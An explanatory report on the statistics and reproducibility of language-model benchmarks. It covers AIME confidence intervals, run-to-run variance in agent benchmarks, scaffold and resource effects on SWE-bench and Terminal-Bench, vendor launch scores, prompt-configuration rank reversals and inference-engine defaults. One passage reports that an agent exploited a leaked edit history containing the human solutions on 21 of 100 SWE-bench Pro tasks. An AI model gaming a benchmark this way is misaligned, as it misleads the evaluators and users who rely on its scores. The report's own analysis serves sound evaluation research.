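For a score of 30 percent, the choice of method hardly matters, and all three intervals are too wide to rank similar models. With 27 or more correct answers, the standard formula gives impossible results, so Bowyer and colleagues are right about the strongest models. They also tested an exact method, Clopper-Pearson, whose intervals are never too narrow but are wider than necessary.

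The Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals are designed for one right-or-wrong result per problem, but careful evaluators now collect ten or more. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose a Bayesian method for repeated runs. It estimates the chance of success on each problem separately and combines the estimates into a score with an interval. They declare no winner while two models' intervals overlap. They tested the method with 11 models and 80 runs on each of four contests, including AIME 2024 and 2025.

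With no prior information, the method gives exactly the same ranking as average accuracy and adds an interval. That interval covers only variation between runs, so it shrinks to zero with enough runs on the same 30 problems and excludes the 6.7 points of item uncertainty. Hariri and colleagues judge rankings from fewer runs by whether they match the ranking after all 80 runs on the same problems. Their method is suited to finding which model did best on this year's contest.

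Scores from few runs also need care because the method starts each problem at a 50 percent chance of success. A model that solves 27 of 30 problems in one run gets an estimate of 63 percent. After 80 runs at 90 percent, the estimate is 89 percent. The overlap rule is also cautious, since two 95 percent intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is significant.

When a model is compared with its own starting point, the most useful confidence interval is for the paired difference, computed from each problem's average score over many runs. With only 30 values, the interval should be based on the t distribution, which makes it about 4 percent wider than the normal distribution would.

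### Scores near the ceiling

By April 2025, the best models had little room left to improve on AIME. Abdin and colleagues list Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92 percent on AIME 2024 and 86.7 percent on AIME 2025, and o3-mini at 88.0 and 82.5 percent. The gap between the two models on the 2024 exam was about one problem.

A benchmark stops distinguishing between models well before any model reaches 100 percent. Once a model solves 25 of the 30 problems, a later model can lead it by at most five, but McNemar's test requires a lead of at least six to show a significant difference in a single paired run. Averaging many runs makes smaller leads detectable, but a comparison between two strong models then depends on the three or four problems that either still misses.

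AIME still leaves small models plenty of room to show improvement. The 4-billion-parameter model that Gkountouras and colleagues trained started at 32.5 percent on AIME 2024. They also tested it on AIME 2026, whose problems are newer than the model's training data. They dropped one problem because its published wording was in dispute, which left 29. Average accuracy moved from 36.1 to 37.1 percent, within the noise. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 51.7 to 58.6 percent, a gain of two problems. They treat the AIME 2026 result mainly as a check that their other gains didn't come from leaked answers.

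## Agent benchmarks, where the software around the model differs

Agent benchmarks test whether a model can complete a job, such as fixing a bug in a large program, whereas an AIME problem only requires a number as its answer. The best known is SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real bug reports in open-source software. The agent reads files, edits code and runs commands, and it solves a task if the changed program passes tests the agent hasn't seen.

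A language model can only produce text, so it needs a scaffold to do any of this. The scaffold sends the model the task, carries out the commands the model writes, puts the results into the next prompt and repeats this until the model finishes or reaches a limit. It also determines what to drop when the record of the work grows too long, and whether to retry after an error. Anthropic points out that SWE-bench therefore tests the whole agent, and that one model's score can vary significantly with the scaffold. (Many researchers call the scaffold a "harness", which is confusing, because it does a different job from EleutherAI's evaluation harness.)

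Long tasks are expensive to write and run, so agent benchmarks are small. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people checked for unclear or unsolvable tasks, has 500. Newer benchmarks are smaller. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66, and FrontierSWE has 34. The strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on each FrontierSWE task. At 50 percent accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for 500 tasks and 6.2 for 66.

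### Twenty-three runs of one configuration

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 runs of one model with identical settings on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require the agent to use outside tools. The model solved 55 tasks (57.9 percent) in its worst run and 73 (76.8 percent) in its best. The average was 69.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

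The sampling error for 95 tasks at that accuracy is √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points. That figure covers both the choice of tasks and the randomness of a single run, yet 23 runs of the same tasks had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If tasks succeed or fail independently, the true standard deviation across reruns can't exceed 4.7 points, and it reaches that only if every task is equally hard. The higher estimate could be chance, but real tasks differ in difficulty, so it's more likely that something affected many tasks at once in some runs, such as a tool server that was down.

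The agent took different steps in each run, and the grading varied too. For each task, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote a new list of criteria and then judged whether the agent had met them, so the same work could pass one list and fail another. Every rerun repeated both the agent's work and the grading, so nobody knows how much of the 5.4 points came from each. Grading one saved set of agent transcripts 23 times would show how much the grading contributed. It may well be a large share, since human experts who read the full record of 95 tasks disagreed with 29 of the official verdicts.

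Fixed grading rules remove this randomness but introduce their own errors. The experts disagreed with 40 of 200 verdicts on BFCL and 11 of 112 on τ²-Bench, two benchmarks that mostly use such rules. In one task, a user asked the agent to cancel two flight reservations and add up the cost of the others. The agent correctly answered $708 but failed because the checker required "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another, the agent was asked to return some orders and passed without doing so, because the checker only compared the database with an expected state in which nothing had changed. These errors are systematic, so repeating the run won't reveal them.

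Careful evaluators average many attempts at each task, but the score still depends on which tasks are chosen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 10 or 15 attempts at each of Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks and a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. The simple formula gives this error if the 660 or 990 attempts are treated as separate tasks. Grouping the attempts by task could give an error this small only if all 66 tasks were equally hard, and the benchmark's maintainers describe a wide spread of difficulty. On Terminal-Bench-Science, with 70 tasks and a similar number of attempts, Anthropic reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points and attributes most of it to the tasks. Something similar is probably true of Terminal-Bench 4.0 if the aim is to predict performance on other tasks of the same kind.

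### One model with several scaffolds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. In one of their main examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench, with 731 public tasks.

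The first figure is the more reliable one. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, run by the benchmark's creators, reports 45.89 percent with a 95 percent interval of ±3.60, while Quesma (2026) lists the second figure as self-reported. Other evaluations of the same model give scores between the two. Two of the sources, Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)* and AI Stats, are sites that collect scores. The third, Future AGI, cites runs by Augment Code, which developed one of the three scaffolds compared.

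| Reported by | Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Scale Labs | SWE-agent | 45.9 |
| Wizwand | SWE-agent | 51.6 |
| Wizwand | mini-SWE-agent | 50.2 |
| Future AGI | Claude Code, Cursor and Auggie | 49.8 to 51.8 |
| AI Stats | not given | 52 |
| Quesma | Claude Code | 55.4 |

SWE-agent appears twice, with scores almost 6 points apart, and Claude Code's two results differ by at least 3.6 points. When one evaluator ran several scaffolds, their scores stayed within about 2 points of each other. Much of the 9.5-point gap therefore probably comes from other differences between the evaluations, such as turn limits or the version of the scaffold.

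For other models the scaffold clearly matters more. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* has results for several models with three scaffolds on the 500-task set:

| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 74.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
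| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6 | 71.1 | 71.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks second of these five models with SWE-agent but last with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line. It solves 38 fewer tasks with the simple scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5's score barely changes, and Qwen3-Coder-Next does slightly better with mini-SWE-agent.

The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs agents on nine benchmarks. Its *SWE-bench Verified Mini* board, based on a 50-task subset, lists each result by scaffold and model. Zhang and colleagues report that moving from SWE-agent to HAL's general-purpose scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68 to 34 percent, GPT-5's from 46 to 12, and o4-mini's by nearly 48 points. Even with 50 tasks, a 34-point drop from 68 percent is significant by McNemar's test, regardless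 of which tasks each run solved. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 fell by the same amount, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 led by 22 points with either scaffold. The results mainly show that a scaffold written for repairing code outperforms a general-purpose one.

Leaderboard entries differ in many ways at once, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold had no retries and kept the whole record of the work in the prompt. The improved scaffold compressed the record and retried failed commands. The full scaffold also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs.

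| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Every model scored 8.5 to 13 points higher with the full scaffold than with the minimal one, while models with the same scaffold differed by at most 5 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the scaffold caused 7.8 times as much variance in scores as the model. They don't claim that this ratio holds in general, and it depends heavily on the study's design, because they picked models that were nearly tied on a public leaderboard and scaffolds that differed widely.

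The study's evidence that scaffolds change the ranking is weaker. Each model came first on one scaffold, and in six of the nine possible comparisons of two models on two scaffolds, the model that did better on one scaffold did worse on the other. If the models were equally good, chance alone would cause about half of the comparisons to reverse like this.

Sometimes the choice of scaffold hardly affects accuracy. Morph (2026), a company that sells a search tool for coding agents, reports a comparison by imec, a Belgian research institute, of Claude Code, Codex and Pi on 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks. With these scaffolds, respectively, the open models Qwen3.8-27B solved 33, 31 and 28 tasks and GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32, 33 and 32. The largest gap is five tasks, and a gap must be at least six to be significant under McNemar's test. Cost differed more. Running GLM-5.3-Flash cost $22.80 with Codex and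 $45 with Claude Code or Pi.

No scaffold is best on every benchmark. LatchBio's *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks* reports that Pi beat Claude Code by 4.6 points on a benchmark of short biology tasks but trailed it by 4.8 points on a benchmark of long tasks.

### When the standard scaffold changes

Even Scale's standardized leaderboard mixes configurations. Its five highest entries used mini-SWE-agent, and others used an older scaffold. The turn limit was 50 for some entries and 250 for others. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.0 points on the leaderboard, but of the two, only Opus 4.6 used mini-SWE-agent. Its lead would be only 1.7 points against Wizwand's figure for Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent.

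A scaffold can also raise scores by accident. The SWE-bench Pro environments contained each project's full edit history, including the human programmer's solution. According to Morph, SWE-agent hid the folder with this history, but mini-SWE-agent didn't. A user who examined 100 tasks run with mini-SWE-agent and Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the agent had exploited the history on 21 of them. The scaffold's maintainers closed the report in March 2026, but Scale hasn't published which version produced which score.

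### Memory, time limits and faulty tasks

Agents install packages, compile programs and run tests, so the computer they work on is part of the pipeline. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, recommends memory and processor power for each task. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, reports how much limits on these resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

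*Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (gu-log, 2026) describes an experiment that ran the same model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings. The strictest treated the recommended amount as a hard ceiling, four others allowed 1.5, 2, 3 or 5 times as much, and the last had no ceiling. The score was 6 points higher without a ceiling than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01). Under the strictest setting, a brief spike in memory could end an attempt, and 5.8 percent of attempts hit infrastructure errors. Looser limits reduced that share.

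Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points. This threshold is lenient for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, because 3 points is fewer than three tasks.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set new resource limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, chose limits that didn't affect the results, and gave every task eight hours. Version numbers now also show what an update requires. A change in the first number means evaluators must rerun their agents, a change in the second means they only need to regrade old runs, and a change in the third means old scores remain valid.

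Early results suggest that independent evaluators can now reproduce each other's scores. Using Claude Code as the scaffold, Anthropic measured 52.3 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 42.0 percent for Claude Fable 5. The public leaderboard lists 51.8 and 44.5 percent for the same models and scaffold.

Faults in the tasks themselves may distort rankings less. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left their order almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.958.

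### The launch results of September 2026

In the first week of September 2026, four companies released models and published their scores on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks from the company Datacurve. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4 percent, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4. Marie (2026) warns in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the four scores do not come from one controlled experiment.

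The best comparison is between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Epoch AI, the public DeepSWE leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent for every model and runs each configuration four times. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* shows that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8 percent in Datacurve's own runs, which were on the leaderboard by late September. The difference is about a third of a task, so the two models are tied. Google's own figure, which Tenten says also came from a version of mini-SWE-agent, matches Datacurve's.

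Muse Spark 1.3's first place means little. Meta ran the evaluation itself, and Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) notes that the result was missing from the public board two days later. Muse Spark's lead over GPT-6 Astra is one or two tasks out of 113, which would be too small to support a ranking even if both models had used the same scaffold.

Claude Fable 5.1's deficit is about seven tasks, so it could reflect a real difference between the models. But Anthropic doesn't name the scaffold for this benchmark in its system card. Anthropic also says that the hidden tests rejected some valid solutions for being more thorough than the reference solution. Datacurve's tests are the same for every model, so this would explain the gap only if other models wrote less thorough code.

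According to the system card, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 when run with Claude Code. The table below lists the models Anthropic compared it with.

| Model | Scaffold | Score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Code | 60.9 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 55.8 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 52.3 | Anthropic |
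| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 42.0 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 37.3 | public leaderboard |

The 13.8-point improvement over Claude Fable 5 is a fair comparison and too large to plausibly be luck. The 3.5-point lead over Claude Opus 5 is only about 1.6 standard errors by Anthropic's figures. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Claude Fable 5.1 and differs only in its safeguards, so the 5.1-point gap between them can't come from a better model.

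Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol were each run with their own developer's scaffold, so the 18.5-point gap between them may come from the scaffolds as well as the models. The gap is larger than most score differences between serious coding scaffolds, so the models probably account for some of it. Measuring how much would require running both models on the same scaffold.

Companies also copied scores from each other's tables. Marie found that OpenAI's Terminal-Bench row repeated four of Anthropic's numbers in sequence and added one from Google. Copying is harmless when the configurations match, but they often don't. On AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 scores 26.9 percent in Anthropic's table and 50.3 percent in Meta's, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 19.6 and 46.7. Claude Opus 5 leads in both tables, but combining its score from Anthropic's with GPT-5.6 Sol's from Meta's would put it almost 20 points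 behind.

Two tables from the same company can also disagree. Tenten's copy of Google's launch results lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 89.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and its predecessor at 85.8 percent. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives 90.8 and 81.6 percent. The improvement is 3.6 points in the first table and 9.2 in the second.

Later launches followed the same pattern. LLM Reference's list shows that Google used mini-SWE-agent for Gemini 4 Argon on DeepSWE, while Moonshot used Claude Code, a competitor's scaffold, for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba tried both for its Qwen models and reported the higher score, which biases the result upward in the same way as keeping the best of several random seeds.

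### Should every model use the same scaffold?

If every model runs in the same scaffold, the scaffold can't explain why one agent did better. A common scaffold also prevents a developer from spending weeks tuning the software for its own model and then running competitors' models with default settings. SWE-bench has a separate leaderboard on which every model uses mini-SWE-agent, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the same approach with Terminus-2, another simple command-line scaffold.

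Even a shared scaffold favors some models, just as SentEval's identical classifier suited some encoders better than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 7.6-point drop with mini-SWE-agent is an example. The problem will probably grow, because developers now train models with particular scaffolds. Willison, in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta as saying that it trained the model together with its coding agent so that the pair would perform best together. A test with mini-SWE-agent usefully measures how well such a model works with unfamiliar software, but it doesn't measure the combination of model and agent that Meta's customers are buying.

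Letting each developer choose the scaffold is better for someone deciding which coding agent to use. Epoch AI lists Terminal-Bench results by combination of model and agent, since the agent can change the score. But when developers choose the scaffold, nobody can tell whether a higher score came from the model or the scaffold. This matters to researchers tracking model progress and to companies that want to build their own agent.

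Developers also don't always test with the software their customers run. Google (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on SWE-bench Pro with an internal version of its Antigravity agent, and Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench with Claude Code in a stripped-down mode. Scores from an internal scaffold are the hardest to defend, because they neither provide a controlled comparison nor fully measure the product.

Zhang and colleagues accept a common scaffold as one valid design. Alternatively, they suggest testing at least two models with at least two scaffolds, keeping the tasks, time limits and grading the same. If two developers' models each ran with both developers' scaffolds, the four scores would show whether one model was better with both scaffolds or only with its own developer's.

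This doubles the agent time required, and with sets this small, each combination of model and scaffold has to be run several times. FrontierSWE has 34 tasks. With five attempts per task and close to 20 hours per attempt, testing one model with one scaffold takes as much as 3,400 hours of agent time.

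## Experiments that change the configuration and hold the model fixed

A common scaffold suits some agents better than others, and a common prompt may also suit some models better than others on ordinary question sets. Several groups have tested this by running the same models on the same questions and changing only the evaluation pipeline. If one configuration were fair to every model, everyone could use it and compare scores directly.

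### OLMES, a documented default

The best case for a single standard comes from *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), the Allen Institute for AI's standard for evaluating base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers first collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Llama 2 13B had five scores, ranging from 48.8 to 67.6. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, it scored about the same as Llama 3 8B (59.4 and 60.2), but in Meta's figures Llama 3 8B was 11 points ahead.

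HELM and the leaderboard already used fixed settings, but their maintainers rarely explained them, and most developers used different ones. OLMES covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks and gives a reason for each setting.

| Setting | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Question:" before the question, "Answer:" after it, and a space before each option's letter | with the space, the letter in the list and the letter in the answer are the same token for all current tokenizers |
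| Solved examples | five, picked by hand | they are of good quality and spread over the answer letters, and more than five rarely helps |
| Number of items | a fixed random 1,000 if the set has more than 1,500 (MMLU stays whole) | prompt formatting usually moves scores more than extra items would |
| Correction for answer length and wording | one per benchmark | a test of four methods on 15 models |
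| Answer format | run two, keep the better score | weak and strong models need different ones |

The corrections matter when the software compares the probabilities of whole answers. Dividing by length helps, but some answers are also improbable because of their wording. "Whirlpool bath" is a less likely phrase than "bathtub" regardless of the question. To correct for this, one method divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after the bare word "Answer:". This method gave the best score for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, another science test, and for 10 of the 15 on ARC-Challenge. On MMLU, it was best for eight models, and dividing by the number of characters was best for seven. Gu and colleagues chose the character correction for MMLU because it needs less computing, which lowered scores by 0.4 points on average. On every benchmark, the correction they chose scored,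 on average, at most 1.1 points below the best correction for each model.

The OLMES rule on answer format addresses the problem that made GPT-NeoX-20B's scores misleadingly low in the MMLU comparisons. OLMES tests every model in both the letter format and a completion format, and keeps the higher score. The completion format leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the answer texts. Gu and colleagues tracked their institute's OLMo-7B-0424 through training. Its letter score on MMLU stayed at chance for about 400 billion tokens and then overtook its completion score, which had levelled off. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 models scored near chance with letters but above it with completion, while Llama 3 70B scored 93.7 with letters and 69.0 with completion.

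Taking the higher of two scores inflates the result slightly by chance. If both formats suited a model equally well, the higher of two independent scores on 1,000 items would be about 0.9 points too high on average. The inflation is smaller here because both formats use the same questions. A bigger problem is that two scores in the same column may come from different formats. OLMES lists Llama 2 7B at 54.2 on ARC-Challenge, using the completion format, and Llama 2 13B at 67.3, using the letter format. Since even Llama 3 70B reached only 69.0 with completion, part of the 13-point gap must come from the change of format. The ranking is probably right, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

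### Twelve models in 26 configurations

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) argues that the choice of configuration decides which model wins. The experiment tested 12 instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 3,679 four-option questions. ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag each supplied 1,000 questions, and TruthfulQA supplied 679. HellaSwag tests whether models can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, and TruthfulQA tests whether they repeat common misconceptions.

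Every model answered every question in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of them combined four prompts with six orders of the options. In these, a program extracted the answer from the model's text. Three of the prompts labeled the options with plain letters, letters in parentheses, or digits, and the fourth used letters after a wordier instruction. The last two configurations used the completion format with slightly different wording. No configuration included solved examples or used randomness in decoding.

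An item is robust for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26, and fragile otherwise. The reference configuration has plain letters in the original order. The table gives each model's score in that configuration and its lowest and highest scores across all 26, in percent.

| Model | Reference | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.0 | 30.6 | 88.6 |
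| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.2 | 52.0 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 82.5 | 30.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 82.2 | 51.4 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 80.0 | 28.4 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.9 | 55.9 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.9 | 38.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.7 | 39.8 | 75.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 69.9 | 28.9 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 | 45.8 | 64.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 62.9 | 47.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7 | 39.5 | 60.8 |

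On average, 85 percent of the questions a model answered correctly in the reference configuration were answered incorrectly in at least one other. Four different models ranked first in at least one configuration, and Mixtral moved from 11th place to first. A typical configuration ordered 29 percent of the 66 pairs of models differently from the reference.

Parupudi also compared models ranked next to each other on the reference leaderboard. Fragile items accounted for 95.7 percent of the gap between them on average, and the two models tied on the items that were robust for both. Parupudi concludes that the stable items don't support the order. But almost no pair could pass this test, because a robust item separates two models only if one answers it correctly all 26 times and the other answers it incorrectly all 26 times. Mixtral and Llama 3.2 3B also tie on the robust items, even though Mixtral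 won in every configuration and led by 8.2 points in the reference, so this criterion counts even a ranking that never reversed as an artefact.

### Are the 26 configurations equally valid?

Parupudi calls all the configurations defensible because each appears in published evaluations. The winners' scores suggest that some of them work badly.

| Configurations | Winner's score | Winners |
|---|---|---|
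| Plain letters (6) | 87–89 | Gemma 4 31B in all six |
| Letters in parentheses (6) | 81–82 | Gemma 4 31B in all six |
| Wordier instruction (6) | 74–75 | Gemma 4 31B in four, Qwen3 14B in two |
| Digits (6) | 60–63 | Qwen3 14B in all six |
| Completion (2) | 61 | Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral, one each |

Gemma 4 31B scores at least 25 points lower when the answer labels are digits instead of letters, though the questions require the same knowledge. One possible cause is how the software extracted answers. It stopped each model after eight tokens and marked an answer wrong if it contained no readable label, so a model that began with a full sentence could be cut off before giving its label. Parupudi recorded the unreadable answers but left separating them from wrong ones to future work.

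OLMES shows that strong models score much lower with the completion format, which suggests that it is a poor choice for these models. Gemma 4 31B's score of 31 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, almost certainly came from this format. With the options in their original order, the model answered 41 percent of the items correctly under every one of the other four prompts, so none of those prompts could have produced the 31 percent score. This one configuration turned at least 65 percent of Gemma's credited answers wrong. The 85 percent figure therefore depends heavily on a few bad configurations. Parupudi's averages imply that changing only the order of the options turns about 20 percent of the credited answers wrong, and changing only the prompt turns about 47 percent wrong, with digits included.

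Mixtral rose from 11th place to first even though its score fell from 62.9 to 60.5 percent. The other models' scores fell further, and Mixtral led Llama 3.3 70B by three items.

Without the two completion configurations, the number of winning models falls from four to two, and Mixtral is no longer one of them. Excluding the digit prompts as well leaves 18 configurations. Gemma 4 31B wins 16, and Qwen3 14B wins the other two, by 10 and 22 questions. A lead of 22 questions is significant by McNemar's test only if the models disagreed on at most 114 of the 3,679 questions, which is unlikely for two models that each miss a quarter of the full set.

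The best model stays the best in nearly every configuration that works reasonably well, but the ranking below it changes more. Qwen3 32B is seventh with plain letters and second with letters in parentheses, and a competent evaluator might use either prompt. Even among the three prompts that use letters, the top model's score ranges from 74 to 89 percent, so a score copied from another paper is useless without its prompt.

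Shortening the test makes first place less stable. On 100 randomly chosen items, an average of 5.1 models came first in at least one configuration, compared with four on the full set. The average was 5.7 on the 100 items that best separated strong models from weak ones, which are the kind that methods for shrinking benchmarks try to keep. Most of the increase from four to 5.7 comes from having fewer items. The 100 most discriminating items were also fragile for 96 percent of the models, compared with 85 percent for all items.

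### Rank reversals on alignment benchmarks

People also use benchmarks to claim that one model is safer or less biased than another. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested such claims with three open models (Qwen2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5) of 7 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits. They varied the prompt, the temperature, the number of solved examples and whether they read the answer from generated text or from the probabilities of the options. This gave 48 configurations on most benchmarks, each with 292 to 295 items.

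For each pair of models, they counted the configurations in which the usual loser won. The table shows the largest share for any pair, which can't exceed 50 percent, and how many of the six possible rankings of the three models occurred.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Reversals, all configurations | Reversals, generated text only | Orders, all configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 48% | 36% | 5 |
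| BBQ | social bias | 44% | 25% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | recognizing implicit hate | 35% | 36% | 5 |
| XSTest | needless refusals | 29% | 36% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | social bias | 25% | – | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, all 12 configurations that used probabilities ranked the models in the same order. Some of the instability on that benchmark therefore comes from mixing two scoring methods, and using only one would remove it. Li and colleagues also dropped the settings with the weakest precedent, a step-by-step prompt and a temperature of 0.7. Without them, the largest share on TruthfulQA fell to 41 percent, and XSTest still produced five of the six orders.

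These percentages don't measure how far apart the models' scores were, because Li and colleagues count a reversal even when the lead is a single item. If a new configuration flips a fifth of the results on 295 items, each score typically moves by 2.6 points through chance alone, so two models with nearly equal scores would often swap places. The experiment shows that a small lead on one of these tests is no basis for calling a model safer, but not that a large lead would be just as fragile.

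Li and colleagues then ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through three widely used packages: EleutherAI's harness, HELM and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. They configured each for 300 items, no solved examples and greedy decoding. The highest and lowest scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ.

The gap between the packages' scores can't be traced to a single cause because several things changed at once. Each package drew its own 300 items. On TruthfulQA, EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of full answers, Inspect compared the letters, and HELM ranked the answers in a third format. Sampling can explain only a small part of the gap, since the difference between two independent samples of 300 items has a standard error of at most about 4 points. Most of the gap must come from how the packages pose and score the questions, but measuring the effect of each difference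 would require rewriting the tasks inside each package.

### The inference engine as a hidden setting

An inference engine is the program that loads a finished model and generates text with it. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Pape, Evertz and Schönherr found 200 of them in use. They ran five open models in five popular engines and in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which served as the reference. They kept the prompts, number format, graphics processor and greedy decoding the same. The table gives the difference between each model's highest and lowest score, in points.

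| Model | GPQA-Diamond (198 items) | GSM8K (1,319 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 8.6 | 16.6 |

The shifts in the three Qwen models' scores are consistent with rounding differences flipping some answers at random, an effect that largely averages out on the longer test. GSM8K is also easy for these models, so fewer of their answers are close enough for rounding to change. The other two models shift most on the longer test, so their shifts must have a systematic cause.

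Pape and colleagues traced these shifts mainly to Ollama, a popular engine for running models on personal computers. It added an extra beginning-of-text marker to the front of the prompt, even when set to leave the prompt unchanged. It also applied a penalty for repeating words, which disrupts step-by-step working. Removing the marker raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. An evaluator who knows about these defaults can correct them, but the rounding differences are harder to remove because they come from the optimizations that make the engines fast.

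Default settings also caused much of the variation in a study of three models with about a billion parameters each. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of running the models on six benchmarks. With greedy decoding and matched settings, the variance between frameworks was 39 percent of the variance under each framework's own defaults. Those defaults differ greatly. For example, vLLM stops after 16 tokens, while Ollama has no limit.

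Even a thin layer of software can change a model's scores. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications, and Hugging Face's own code both called the same loaded copy of Llama 3.2 1B. LangChain handled the prompt differently, and the model's scores differed by 4.9 points on average. For Gemma 3 1B, the average difference was only 0.2 points.

### Rankings that hold when scores do not

In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." He argues that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, and that the scores were never going to carry over from one setting to another.

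The main evidence comes from image recognition. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how model rankings on ImageNet, the field's central benchmark, carried over to many other datasets, but accuracies did not. Researchers then built ImageNot, a noisy collection of web images that matched ImageNet only in size. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet.

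A little notation shows when this should happen. Write the score of model m in configuration c as

s(m, c) = a(m) + b(c) + d(m, c)

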